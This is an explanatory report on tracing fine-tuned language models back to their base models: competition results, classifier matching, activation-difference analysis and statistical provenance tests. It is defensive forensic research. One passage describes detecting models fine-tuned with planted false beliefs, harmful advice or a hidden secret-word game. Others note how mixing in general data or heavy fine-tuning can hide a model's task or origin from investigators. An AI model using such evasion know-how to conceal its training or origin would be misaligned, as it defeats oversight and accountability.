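The two models that most teams identified had the most distinctive output. When Nguyen sent the single word "Hi." to the model fine-tuned from CodeGen, it returned what looked like documentation for a greeting function. The model fine-tuned from XLNet, asked to continue "the best way to", soon began repeating "visually" and "visionary".

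Descendants of small, general-purpose English models were much harder to trace. The two GPT-2 descendants and those of DistilGPT-2 and GPT-Neo drew 10 correct answers out of a possible 52, or 19%, compared with the 8% expected from guessing. The 19% figure is probably more relevant to cases where a thief adapts a general model to an ordinary job.

Results also differed greatly between the two models fine-tuned from GPT-2. Four teams identified the one fine-tuned on film reviews, but none identified the one fine-tuned on COVID-19 papers.

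### The winners' clues

The three leading contestants worked by hand, writing prompts, reading the answers and reasoning from public documentation about how each base model was developed. Their methods are fairly well documented because the rules required prize winners to publish them.

A model can't learn from its pretraining about events that happened afterwards. Aggarwal used prompts about topics such as the current president and COVID-19 to estimate when developers had collected the base model's training text. This approach assumes that fine-tuning doesn't add later knowledge, which was false for the GPT-2 descendant that no team identified. GPT-2 dates from before the pandemic, but this descendant had been fine-tuned on papers about COVID-19. A contestant who saw it write fluently about the virus would have had reason to rule out GPT-2, the correct answer. Merkhofer and colleagues don't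 say why every team missed this model.

A model's inability to answer questions about the pandemic is a more reliable clue to its base than correct answers, because it could have learned about the pandemic at any stage of training. If it can't answer them, its base probably didn't train on much text from 2021, although fine-tuning can also remove information from a model.

BLOOM's developers trained it on dozens of languages, while most of the other base models were trained mainly on English. Nguyen gave the descendant of the larger BLOOM model the beginning of a Vietnamese sentence about seahorses, and it continued in good Vietnamese that they were among the most popular snacks of the day. The claim is doubtful, but few of the listed models could have written the sentence. Seven teams identified this model, but only one identified the descendant of the smaller BLOOM model, although both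 BLOOM models were nominally trained on the same languages. Contestants also worked out that one anonymous model had been trained on Beatles lyrics, but they couldn't use this to find its base.

Developers had trained some base models mainly on one kind of text, such as program code or conversation, and contestants assumed that models fine-tuned from them would keep producing that kind of text. This assumption worked well for CodeGen but less well for DialoGPT, which writes short conversational replies, perhaps because a general model fine-tuned on dialogue would also write such replies.

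*Special tokens.* The markers that developers put between documents in the training text can hint at a model's origin, just as Miqu's prompt format pointed to Mistral. Aggarwal put particular models' markers into his prompts. A model trained with a marker should react to it as a boundary, while another may treat it as a meaningless string of characters. This reaction is closer to an inherited trait than most of the other clues, but it isn't unique to one model, since GPT-Neo and GPT-J use GPT-2's vocabulary, including its end-of-text marker.

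*Matching answers.* Nguyen also looked for prompts that a base model and its descendant completed in the same way. One was a review of the video game Hollow Knight by someone who found part of the game infuriating but didn't think it spoiled the whole. Asked to complete a sentence about the reviewer's opinion of the game, every base model in the GPT family answered "icky". So did anonymous model 9, which came from GPT-J. Because several of the twelve base models gave this answer, it is evidence that model 9 came from the GPT family, but not of which model in the family it came from.

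*Loading times.* Two anonymous models took much longer to load than the others and failed to respond more often. Nguyen and the runner-up, Youlong Ding, attributed them to the largest base models. GPT-J could take several minutes to answer, and Nguyen argues that connection speed can't explain the differences because Hugging Face hosted every model. For model 9, this complements the previous clue, since GPT-J is by far the largest GPT model on the list. Loading times would be nearly useless in a real case, because they also depend on the operator's hardware and number of users, and even a good estimate of a model's size wouldn't distinguish it from others of that size.

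These clues depend on judgement as well as on the list of candidates. Foley and colleagues later turned the winner's approach into fixed rules, which correctly attributed five of ten fine-tuned models.

### Automatic methods

In *An Unsuccessful Approach to LLM Attribution*, Joseph Lucas describes trying to match fine-tuned models to their base models without relying on judgement. He expected fine-tuning to change a model's answers mainly for prompts resembling the new training data, so a sufficiently strange prompt should get much the same answer from a fine-tuned model as from its base. He therefore prompted the models with random strings of 16 to 64 characters (letters, digits, punctuation marks and spaces) and compared their answers using Jaro similarity, a score based on how many characters two strings share in roughly the same places.

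To use fewer prompts, Lucas first searched for a single string that made the twelve base models answer as differently as possible. He sent the best one he found to the anonymous models. One answer exactly matched a base model's, but the rest were too different to pair up. He then sent about fifty random strings to all 24 models and submitted the pairs with the most similar answers. Three pairs were correct, which could have happened by chance.

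Lucas's measurement was very noisy, so the failure doesn't refute his idea. At temperature 3.0 a model may continue the same string in many ways, so comparing one answer from each model character by character could miss a real similarity. The organisers' automatic method also used random strings, and got six right. It collected 100 continuations of each string from each model and compared how often they began with each character. It also used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations instead of drawing them at random. Contestants couldn't use beam search on the anonymous models, and the organisers generated hundreds of times as much text as Lucas, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most.

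Strange prompts can also work better when the investigator has a reason to choose them. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* links several of OpenAI's instruction-following models to their GPT-3 bases using a few odd tokens. These tokens were already known to make GPT-3 models misbehave, and the misbehaviour survived the further training.

Dhanani and Rafi (2022) came fourth with the best automatic entry, described in *Artificial Interrogation for Attributing Language Models*. They drew 90 prompts from ten datasets, including film reviews, exam questions and translations. Like Lucas, they expected a fine-tuned model to resemble its base most on subjects outside its new specialty. They didn't know the specialties, so they covered as many subjects as they could.

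They tried four ways of comparing the answers. Two measured similarity directly, one with scores for rating machine translations and the other by comparing the words used. The third was a classifier trained to identify which of the twelve bases had produced an answer. The fourth used twelve classifiers, each predicting only whether one particular base could have produced the answer.

Dhanani and Rafi entered the single classifier, which matched six of the twelve anonymous models to the correct base. This is odd, because in their own tests it had been right only 9% to 10% of the time, against 8.3% for guessing among twelve bases. Those tests apparently scored one answer at a time, while the competition entry averaged the classifier's predictions over 90 answers from each model, which would strengthen a weak signal. Dhanani and Rafi don't explain the difference, though, and with only twelve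 models it is hard to know which result to trust.

### Elimination and positive identification

Merkhofer and colleagues concluded that the successful methods wouldn't scale to a longer list of candidates, especially if many had trained on the same data. The methods also didn't establish a fingerprint that could identify a stolen model when other candidates couldn't be eliminated. For example, code output suggested CodeGen because no other base model on the list wrote much code, and slow responses suggested GPT-J because the others were smaller. If the list had included another large GPT model or another code model, the same observations would not have been enough to identify the base model.

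The list was also too short to show how rare any of the traits were. If only one of its twelve base models shows a trait, and the other eleven were a random sample of all language models, the trait could still occur in as many as 24% of models at the usual 95% confidence level (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). The eleven weren't a random sample, so the true share could be even higher.

To see how much the length of the list matters, take an invented clue that appears in 90% of a base model's descendants and 5% of other models. A contestant who starts with thirteen equally likely answers (twelve bases and "none") and finds the clue can be 60% confident in the match:

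0.9 / (0.9 + 12 × 0.05) = 0.6

With 1,000 equally likely bases, the same clue gives a confidence of 1.8%. There could be even more candidates, since Foley and colleagues counted more than 12,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in May 2023, and any of them could serve as a base.

Elimination also fails if the true base isn't on the list, and the competition included one such case. It was a Google Reformer model, apparently trained from scratch on *Crime and Punishment*, and if so it had no base at all. One team in thirteen correctly answered "none", which is no better than random guessing. A single model is too few to measure how often the methods would identify the wrong base.

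The scoring didn't encourage caution either, because it penalized a wrong match no more than an unanswered question. It therefore made sense for contestants to name a base model whenever they thought it more likely than "none", however unsure they were.

Dhanani and Rafi entered a single classifier that always names one of the twelve bases, so it could never have got the Reformer right. Their set of twelve classifiers could answer "none", because all twelve might reject the text. They preferred the single classifier because it had done slightly better in their tests, but those tests contained no text from models outside the list and so gave no credit for the ability to answer "none". They think this was the main reason the single classifier did better.

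Contestants correctly answered "none" no more often than chance. This matters most for the theft in the competition's scenario, because if a thief has fine-tuned a private model, an outside investigator who has only public models to compare it with should answer "none".

The owner of the private model is better placed because it only has to test whether a suspect model descends from its own. That test doesn't require a complete list of alternative base models, but it does require a known false-positive rate, which none of the published entries measured. Later researchers developed tests for a single named base model with a calculated error rate. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* describes one that relies on traces of the order in which the base model saw its training data.

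## How the fine-tuning task changes what can be traced

In the 2022 competition, GPT-2 was harder to recognise after fine-tuning on COVID-19 papers than after fine-tuning on film reviews. This suggests that the task affects how easily an outsider can identify the base model, but the competition's models differed in too many other ways to show it. In 2023, Foley and colleagues at Imperial College London and IBM Research published *Matching Pairs*, which seems to be the first controlled study of the question. They built automatic methods for matching fine-tuned models to their bases, then fine-tuned the same two bases on different kinds of text to see which made matching harder.

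### Ten parents and ten descendants

They used ten of the competition's twelve base models, leaving out the two largest, GPT-J and the bigger BLOOM. Each base model had exactly one descendant in the test set, a model that someone had already published on Hugging Face. As in the competition, the investigator could read the descendants' answers but not their weights.

The researchers trained a separate classifier for each base model. It reads a prompt with its answer and decides whether the answer looks like the work of that base or of something else. The classifiers were themselves versions of BERT, a small language model often used for sorting text, and answers from the other nine families served as examples of "something else". One answer is weak evidence, so the method adds up votes over many prompts p₁ to p_K:

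score(b, m) = h_b(m(p₁)) + h_b(m(p₂)) + … + h_b(m(p_K))

Here m(p) is the fine-tuned model's answer to prompt p, and h_b is 1 if base b's classifier recognises the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The paper's formula matches each base to the descendant with the most votes. Choosing among descendants is easier than the task in most real cases, where an investigator has only one suspect model.

In Foley and colleagues' study, one investigator had ten additional fine-tuned models, one per base model, and could train the classifiers on their answers. The other investigator could only prompt the base models, and so had to train the classifiers on the base models' answers and assume that the fine-tuned models would still answer similarly.

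The restricted investigator used the best method, which matched eight of the ten models. It failed on the descendants of GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, and of DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate GPT-2. Closely related models are apparently hard to tell apart by their text.

Simpler methods did worse, though not always by much. One method, which needed no training, looked for prompts that a base and a descendant answered identically, and it matched five descendants. This probably depends on answers having little randomness, which an investigator can't count on. Fixed rules based on the competition winner's clues also matched five, but failed on others partly because models shared traits. For example, DialoGPT and the DistilGPT-2 descendant both replied in short sentences.

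*Perplexity* matched only one, which is what random pairing would achieve on average. It measures how surprising a model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

Small fine-tuned models produce a lot of repetitive text, which almost any model can predict well. This weakens tests of origin based on the idea that a base model should assign unusually high probability to text from models fine-tuned from it.

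Ten models are too few to give a precise success rate, and the exact 95% confidence interval for eight out of ten runs from about 44% to 97%. Even this interval is too favorable, because Foley and colleagues tried many versions of the method on the same ten descendants and eight was the best score. Every suspect in the test also had a listed parent, so the test doesn't measure how often the method would wrongly name a parent for a model with no listed parent.

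### More knowledge and more prompts

Surprisingly, the investigator who knew less did better. Foley and colleagues attribute this to the practice descendants, each of which had been fine-tuned for its own task. A classifier that learns from such a model learns to recognize the task as well as the parent. In their list of models, BLOOM's practice descendant and GPT-Neo's descendant in the test set both wrote Beatles lyrics. A classifier could easily have learned to treat Beatles lyrics as a sign of BLOOM, and so traced GPT-Neo's descendant to the wrong parent.

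The better-informed classifiers did score higher on another measure, the probability of ranking an answer from a true descendant above one from an unrelated model. The researchers think these classifiers were better at rejecting unrelated models but also more likely to reject a true descendant.

With the same 150 hand-picked prompts, the restricted investigator's classifier matched six models, as did the better-informed investigator's two best classifiers. An extra stage of training on 10,000 prompts from The Pile, a large public collection of text, raised the restricted investigator's total to eight. None of the better-informed investigator's classifiers in the comparison had that stage. So the practice models didn't help, but the study doesn't show that having them is a disadvantage.

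The large set of prompts did not help by itself either. This table gives the number of correct matches out of ten for the restricted investigator, with and without further training on the hand-picked prompts.

| Prompts from The Pile | Used alone | Followed by the 150 hand-picked prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3 | 5 |
| 500 | 1 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 6 |
| 2,000 | 6 | 7 |
| 4,000 | 5 | 8 |
| 6,000 | 4 | 8 |
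| 8,000 | 2 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 8 |

The left-hand results vary with no clear trend, although the classifiers became more accurate on single answers up to about 6,000 prompts. The trend is probably missing because extra votes cancel random errors but not systematic ones. In an invented example, GPT-2's classifier matches 60% of the answers from GPT-2's true descendant to GPT-2, but also 65% of those from an unrelated model whose task happens to resemble GPT-2's training text. The true descendant would then get more votes than the unrelated model about 30% of the time with 20 prompts, but almost never with 10,000.

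The choice of prompts seems to matter more. Foley and colleagues picked their 150 prompts to bring out what was distinctive about each base model's training data, such as a particular language. The Pile is mostly English prose and code, which many of the base models would continue in much the same way.

### The same model on four kinds of text

So far the ten descendants had differed in both parent and task. To isolate the task, Foley and colleagues took two base models, DistilGPT-2 and Multilingual-MiniLM, and fine-tuned each on four datasets:

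- film reviews from IMDb, in English
- GLUE, a varied set of English exercises in language understanding, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another
- Amazon product reviews in six languages
- web text in Tajik

They varied the number of *epochs* (complete passes through the data). Then they fixed it at ten and varied the size of the dataset. They measured success with the F1 score of the base model's classifier, which combines precision P (the share of its "yes" verdicts that are right) with recall R (the share of the true descendant's answers that it recognises):

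F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For Multilingual-MiniLM, the kind of text used for fine-tuning clearly affected the classifier's score. Film reviews lowered the score at first, but it then rose with further epochs, as it did with product reviews. Larger datasets of either kind of review also raised it. More training on reviews therefore made the parent easier to recognise, contrary to what one would expect if fine-tuning gradually removed its traces. Scores with GLUE were lower and hardly changed with more training, apart from an unexplained peak at the sixth epoch. Scores with Tajik text were much worse throughout.

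The researchers attribute this to how closely the new text matches the text the base model was trained on. Multilingual-MiniLM was trained on CC-100, a collection of web pages in about a hundred languages, which probably contained plenty of text like the reviews but no Tajik. A model that trains on familiar material can keep most of its earlier behavior, while one that has to learn a new language may lose the behavior the classifier relies on. The researchers attribute the GLUE result to the variety of its exercises, which led the model to give generic answers to the test prompts. They conclude that the kind and variety of the new data matter more than the amount of training.

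DistilGPT-2 doesn't fit this account so well. Its classifier did badly on all four datasets, however long the training. Foley and colleagues point out that DistilGPT-2 was trained on mostly English web pages, which would make product reviews in other languages unfamiliar. But the film reviews and GLUE are in English, and film reviews can't be very different from ordinary web text. The classifier for DistilGPT-2 may simply have been weak to begin with, since it had already failed in the main test.

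The conclusion therefore rests largely on one base model, Multilingual-MiniLM, which is an odd case because its developers built it to classify and compare text, not to write it. Fine-tuning may partly have taught it to write at all, which would be another reason for its scores to rise with more training. The researchers also judged how well the datasets fitted from descriptions of their contents, without measuring it. The explanation is plausible and consistent with the untraceable COVID-19 model, but for these models it is closer to a hypothesis than an established result.

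It is harder still to say what this implies for current models, which are hundreds or thousands of times larger than DistilGPT-2 (82 million weights). Developers now train models on so much text in so many languages that few commercial tasks would be truly unfamiliar to them, which should help the investigator. But developers also use much of the same text as each other. Foley and colleagues noted this problem in 2023, when two of the base models they discussed, GPT-J and OPT, had both been trained on The Pile. If base models resemble each other more, a fine-tuned model inherits fewer features that could show which one it came from.

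### Later evidence on unfamiliar data

No one seems to have directly replicated the four-dataset experiment on current models. The closest later test is in *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which addresses a similar question for methods that need the suspect model's weights. The researchers trained small models from scratch on OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages, then continued the training on either simple children's stories or program code. They tried four existing fingerprinting methods on the resulting models. As a control, they gave the same further training to a second model that had been trained on the same web pages but started from different random numbers.

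After training on the children's stories, three of the four methods recognised the true descendant, although one of the three also accepted the control as a descendant. All four missed the true descendant after training on the code. Li and colleagues conclude that these methods largely measure how similar the models' training data is, and only appear to measure descent. Their own method, which looks for traces of the random numbers a model started from, was right in all four cases. These are small models too, and the results don't directly show how well tests on outputs work. But they support the idea that unfamiliar data makes a model's parent hard to trace, and they show that white-box access doesn't guarantee that the parent can be identified.

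The amount of training may also matter. Li and colleagues tested published models derived from the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2. All the methods gave very strong matches for a finance model trained on five million tokens and for Vicuna 1.5, trained on 370 million. For Code Llama, trained on 500 billion, two of the four existing methods failed. The researchers' own method gave far weaker evidence than for the first two models, though the result still passed their 1% threshold. Code Llama had the most training and also some of the least familiar data, so either or both could explain the weaker results. A thief adapting a model to one narrow task would normally use an amount of text much closer to the finance model's.

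Work on black-box tests has moved towards features that should survive fine-tuning better. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, warn that adaptation can change the traits of a model's responses even when their meaning stays the same, so they compare models' decisions and ignore the wording. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports detecting more than 81% of the descendants of each of five base models from their outputs, with under 1.5% false positives. The descendants had been further trained or quantised. Those figures are much more encouraging than the 2023 results, but an average over many descendants doesn't show how well the test would work on a model fine-tuned for one unusual task.

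### Reading the task from the internals

An investigator who has both the suspect model and its parent can also try to work out what the suspect was fine-tuned to do. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this is often surprisingly easy.

Their method uses *activations*, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes each token. They fed 10,000 samples of ordinary text, unrelated to the task, to the fine-tuned model and to its parent. At the middle layer they subtracted the parent's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the result over all the samples for each of the first five token positions:

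δⱼ = average of (h_fine-tuned,ⱼ − h_parent,ⱼ)

This average difference contained a good deal of useful information, which suggests that fine-tuning had changed the model even when it was not doing its task. The researchers read the difference in two ways. They inserted it into the model while the model processed a simple word-repeating prompt, and noted which words then became most likely. They also added a scaled-up version of it to the activations while the model generated text, which is called *steering*.

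One model had been fine-tuned on documents containing false advice about baking cakes. When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing instructions for baking a cake. Another had acquired a preference for cats from training data that contained only number sequences, and words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" still appeared in its activations.

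Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models, made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Researchers had trained them to state false facts as true, give harmful advice, express a love of cats, or play a game in which they hint at a secret word. Minder and colleagues had an automated agent built on GPT-5 interpret the traces, so that the results wouldn't depend on their own reading. The agent could also send five prompts to both the fine-tuned model and its parent. A second language model graded the agent's conclusions from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly that the agent had identified the general subject.

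The investigator with the traces earned a grade of at least 2 for 91% of the models, or all but three. It earned at least 4, which required specific details, for 30%. An investigator that could only chat with the two models earned these grades for 39% and 1%, even with 50 prompts. When the first investigator had the traces but no prompts, it earned them for 82% and 24%. Language models assigned the grades, which the researchers acknowledge adds noise, but three different graders agreed closely.

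For five false facts on two models, the researchers also tried subtracting the activations of the raw pretrained model instead of those of the chat model that had been fine-tuned. The automatic investigator did about as well, even though the difference now included the effects of all the chat training. An investigator might therefore be able to use a slightly earlier ancestor, but the researchers knew the ancestor in every case. The method needs the activations of both models, so in practice the weights of both, and it doesn't test whether one model was derived from the other. An investigator has to identify the parent first by other means, such as comparing weights.

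### Why the traces appear, and how to remove them

Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions a little by always favouring cakes. To test this, they replaced the component of each fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the corresponding component from its parent. Predictions on the fine-tuning text got worse, as expected. On ordinary text they improved for two of the three models, so the constant bias had been making those predictions somewhat worse. The result for the third model was less clear, perhaps because its activations had moved so far from the parent's that any replacement disturbed it.

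This explanation suggests that mixing other text into the training data is an easy way to hide the task. Adding 4,000 samples of general web text to 40,000 documents about a false fact already weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the automatic investigator's average grade no longer rose above 2 for any model tested. The mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, mildly in most cases but noticeably for the smallest Llama model. Using fewer training documents had similar effects on both the traces and the learning. Switching from LoRA to full fine-tuning didn't weaken the traces, and if anything made them slightly stronger.

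Mixing in general data is a common way to stop a model forgetting what it knew, so a thief may weaken the traces of fine-tuning without meaning to hide anything. The 33 models were built for research, and most were trained on unusually uniform data. When Minder and colleagues examined ordinary chat models, they found little or no trace of the chat training. Three models adapted to biomedical images, food and satellite images showed only faint signs of their subject, though in some cases these were enough for the automatic investigator to describe it. The traces in a real product for summarising contracts would probably be stronger than in these models and weaker than in the cake model.

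Fine-tuning on narrow, unfamiliar text can change a model's answers so much that they no longer reveal its parent, and it can also make the task easy to identify from the activations. If both effects come from a constant bias towards the training text, then a thief who mixes in general data to hide the task would also preserve more of the parent's ordinary behaviour, making the parent easier to trace from the outputs. Neither of the two research groups that studied these effects tested this.

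Knowing the task could also help an investigator who has only black-box access to a service. If a seized model's activations suggest that it was fine-tuned to work with court judgments, that is modest evidence that it runs a website selling summaries of them, though anyone could have fine-tuned another model for the same job. The investigator would also know which subjects to avoid in test prompts.

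## Statistical tests on a suspect model's outputs

The 2022 contestants and Foley and colleagues all tried to pick the most likely parent model from a list. An owner who suspects a particular service instead needs to know whether the suspect model descends from the owner's model, and how often a positive result would be wrong. In 2025, two research groups published tests that provide both answers from a model's outputs.

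Both tests produce a *p-value*, the probability of getting evidence at least as strong as that observed if some innocent explanation, called the *null hypothesis*, were true. A small p-value counts against only that explanation. The two groups chose different null hypotheses, and this choice largely determines what their results can support.

### Agreement on the next token

A fine-tuned model often continues a sentence with the same token as its parent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) based a test on this observation in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. They had language models write thousands of unfinished sentences, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate", then gave each one to the suspect and the candidate base and counted how often both models chose the same next token. They avoided sentences with an obvious next word, since almost any two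 models would agree on those.

No fixed level of agreement proves descent. The large and medium versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained separately, agreed on 64% of one set of prompts, while the average for pairs of base models was 33%. The researchers therefore also measured how often the suspect agreed with *control models*, which resemble the candidate in purpose and ability but can't be the suspect's ancestors. The suspect has to agree with the candidate more often than with any control, by a margin larger than chance would explain.

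Take an invented example. An investigator sends 1,000 prompts to a suspect, which agrees with the candidate on 62% of them and with the most similar control on 50%. The standard error of the difference between the two percentages is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022

The gap of 0.12 is about 5.4 standard errors. If the suspect's true rate of agreement were the same for both models, a gap this large in the candidate's favour would occur about 3 times in 100 million. With only 100 prompts, the same percentages would give a gap of about 1.7 standard errors and a p-value of about 4%.

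The investigator has to repeat this comparison for every control, and each comparison could give a false alarm. If ten independent comparisons each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. Nikolić and colleagues correct for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be no more than 0.05/10, the next no more than 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. They declare a match only if every comparison passes, so a single control that agrees with the suspect almost as often as the candidate does is enough to prevent a match. For one named candidate, requiring every comparison to pass would keep the probability of a false match by chance below 5% even without the correction.

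### Accuracy, and what the 5% leaves out

The researchers tried the test on two collections of models from Hugging Face. One had ten base models with 1 to 4 billion weights and ten fine-tuned descendants of each. The other had smaller models: 57 bases, 383 descendants and 148 models with no known parent. The researchers inferred the parents of some of the smaller models from names, descriptions or similar weights, so a few of the parents they treated as correct may be wrong. All the base models in a collection served as both candidates and controls.

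Precision and recall in this table count models instead of single answers, and a match is right only if it names the true parent.

| Prompts | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Using more prompts reveals more descendants but lowers the precision. Nikolić and colleagues explain that more prompts bring out weaker similarities, some of which have causes other than descent. The 5% limit covers only errors due to chance in the choice of prompts, not errors that arise because unrelated models really behave alike, for instance because their developers used similar data. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate a limit for that second kind of error and can only measure it by experiment.

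Precision also doesn't show the false-positive rate, which matters most to an accused developer. At 2,000 prompts, the results for the smaller models imply about 295 correct matches and 26 wrong ones. The researchers don't report how many of the 26 involved models with no known parent. If all of them did, the test would have wrongly assigned a parent to about 17% of such models.

When the researchers named one candidate in advance, precision rose to nearly 100%. But they had picked the wrong candidates at random, so these were rarely the models the suspects most resembled. An owner usually accuses a service because it already looks like the owner's model, so real disputes will more often involve suspects that closely resemble the owner's model but don't derive from it.

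The test's precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. With four controls picked at random, it fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which included many specialised models. If the candidate and the suspect both write code and none of the controls do, the candidate will resemble the suspect more closely than the controls do, even if the two are unrelated.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), by Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues at Stanford University, gives a clear example of the test wrongly linking two models. EleutherAI had separately trained two versions of Pythia, a research model with 1.4 billion weights, one on The Pile and the other on the same collection without its duplicates. The two versions agreed on 79.8% of next tokens, while a true descendant of the first version agreed with it on only 77.1%. None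 of the ten controls, which were the larger base models from Nikolić and colleagues' own study, exceeded 65%, so the test would have declared the two versions related, with a p-value of about 0.00001. The prompts came from The Pile itself, which probably raised the agreement. A control trained on The Pile might have prevented the error, but the investigator would have to know that one was needed, and few developers now disclose their training data.

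### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues proposed a test whose error rate doesn't depend on controls. It relies on two facts about pretraining. Developers normally shuffle the training text at random, and models remember text they saw late in training slightly better than text they saw early. A base model therefore carries a faint trace of one particular shuffle, and its descendants inherit it. A model trained separately on exactly the same text in another order doesn't have this trace. (A palimpsest is a reused parchment on which older writing still shows through.)

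To run the test, the owner takes a random sample of n passages from the training data and notes each one's position in the base model's training order. The owner then measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each passage and calculates the rank correlation ρ between probability and position. The correlation is positive if the suspect model tends to assign higher probabilities to passages from later in training.

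The p-value follows from the shuffle. Suppose the suspect has nothing to do with the base model's training run. The order of the passages was then one random draw from all the possible orders, and nothing about the suspect depends on which one came up. The owner can shuffle the positions m more times and recalculate ρ each time. The true order is no more likely than any of the m new ones to give the highest value, so

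p = (1 + number of new shuffles with ρ at least as high) / (m + 1)

If the true order gives a higher ρ than all 999 new shuffles, p is 1 in 1,000. This holds regardless of what the training text contains, how similar the two models are or what other models exist. A shared dataset, which made the test on next tokens misleading, cannot raise the rate of false matches here above 1 in 1,000.

In practice the shuffling is unnecessary, because statisticians already know how ρ behaves when there is no relationship. For a large sample, z is roughly ρ × √n. A correlation of 0.01 could easily be chance with 10,000 passages (z = 1), but with a million it gives z = 10 and a p-value of about 10⁻²³. Kuditipudi and colleagues mostly found correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a great many passages.

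Some passages are easier than others for any model to predict, which adds noise to the test. The researchers reduce this noise by subtracting the log-probabilities that an unrelated *reference model* assigns to the same passages. For one Pythia model and 20 million tokens of text, the p-value was 0.21 without a reference model and 0.008 with Llama 3 as the reference. With a separately trained Pythia of the same size, it was 8 × 10⁻²⁰. A Pythia with 410 million weights, about a seventeenth of that size, still gave a p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, so the reference model can be small. A poor reference weakens the test but doesn't produce false matches, provided that it is unrelated to the base model's training run.

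The owner must therefore have kept the training text, or a random sample of it, and a record of its order. EleutherAI and the Allen Institute publish these records, so anyone can run the test for Pythia or for the Allen Institute's OLMo models. For most other models, only the developer can run it. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer who won't disclose everything could let a third party check the result using part of the record, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

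A third party should also want proof that the order of the passages is genuine. An owner who reveals it only after making an accusation could have sorted the passages to fit the suspect's probabilities. The owner would rule this out by depositing a cryptographic hash of the order (a short code that changes if anyone alters the record) before releasing the model.

A low p-value shows that the suspect isn't independent of the base model's training run, but it doesn't quite show derivation, because a new model trained on the base model's answers might in principle pick up a little of the trace. The test can distinguish stages of training because each stage has its own shuffle. If Mistral kept the order of the data it used to retrain Llama 2 into the model that leaked as Miqu, it could test for that stage alone, and other descendants of Llama 2 should not match.

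### Results when the investigator can send prompts

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested just over 40 published models fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The test gave p-values of 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six of them. It gave no p-value below 0.1 for six unrelated models, including one that EleutherAI had trained with a different random seed. The test also suggests that one Pythia model was mislabelled. The model was labelled as trained on deduplicated data, but it showed no correlation with that dataset's order (p = 0.91) and a highly significant one with the order of the full Pile (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰).

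The four weakest results for Pythia all came from the smallest models in the test. One of these, a finance model, had a p-value of 0.64, which is no evidence that it came from Pythia. The three models with the highest p-values had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexities between 90 and 270, compared with about 20 for the base model. The researchers think an operator can escape detection through fine-tuning only by seriously damaging the model. That argument is good for a general assistant but weaker for a narrow tool, because the buyer of a finance model may not care how well it predicts text on other subjects. Larger models memorize more of their training text, so the trace should be easier to find in them, and they are also the models most worth stealing.

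If a service returns only text, without probabilities, the investigator can still give the suspect model the beginning of a passage and record whether it produces the true next token. With one query for each of about three million passages, this test gave a p-value of 0.00016 for OLMo-7B. That result is for the base model itself, and testing a fine-tuned descendant would probably require more queries.

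Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that a test on 64 million tokens would cost only $179 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. But the test would require 56 million separate requests, while the winner of the 2022 competition sent 1,212. Any operator who looked at the logs would notice that many requests. The test also assumes that the service will continue a raw fragment of text, which a product that adds its own instructions to every message may not do.

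### Published text alone

In the propaganda cases that worried the organisers of the 2022 competition, an investigator may have only a collection of posts. Kuditipudi and colleagues developed two methods for this situation, both based on the order of the training data.

Models sometimes repeat short phrases from their training text, and they repeat recent ones more often. One method uses this to test whether posts came from the owner's model. The owner builds a searchable index of the training data, counts how many runs of up to eight tokens in the posts also occur in each batch of training text, and checks whether later batches have more matches. For text from an unmodified Pythia model, the researchers say they needed several hundred thousand tokens before p-values became consistently low. But in their results, the median p-value was still 0.30 at 640,000 tokens and fell below 0.05 only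 at 1.28 million, which is about 32,000 posts of 40 tokens. After further training equal to a tenth of the original run, it took 19.2 million tokens to get below 0.05. The researchers accept that the method can't identify the source of a few posts, but think it could help a developer estimate how much of the text on a whole platform comes from its model.

The other method needs far less text but far more computing. The owner takes a copy of the base model saved late in its training and repeats the rest of the training several times, reshuffling the remaining data each time. The retrained copies differ from the original only in the order of the final training data, so they are almost perfect controls. If the original model assigns the posts a higher probability than the retrained copies do, the posts probably came from the original or a model related to it.

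In experiments with tiny models that wrote children's stories, 320 tokens were enough for p-values below 0.001, even though the researchers had repeated only the last 2% of the training. For OLMo 2, with 7 billion weights, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014. That figure is less reliable than it looks because the researchers had only two retrained copies for comparison. Among three models, the original would rank first by chance one time in three. The small p-value depends on assuming a normal distribution whose spread the researchers estimated from two numbers.

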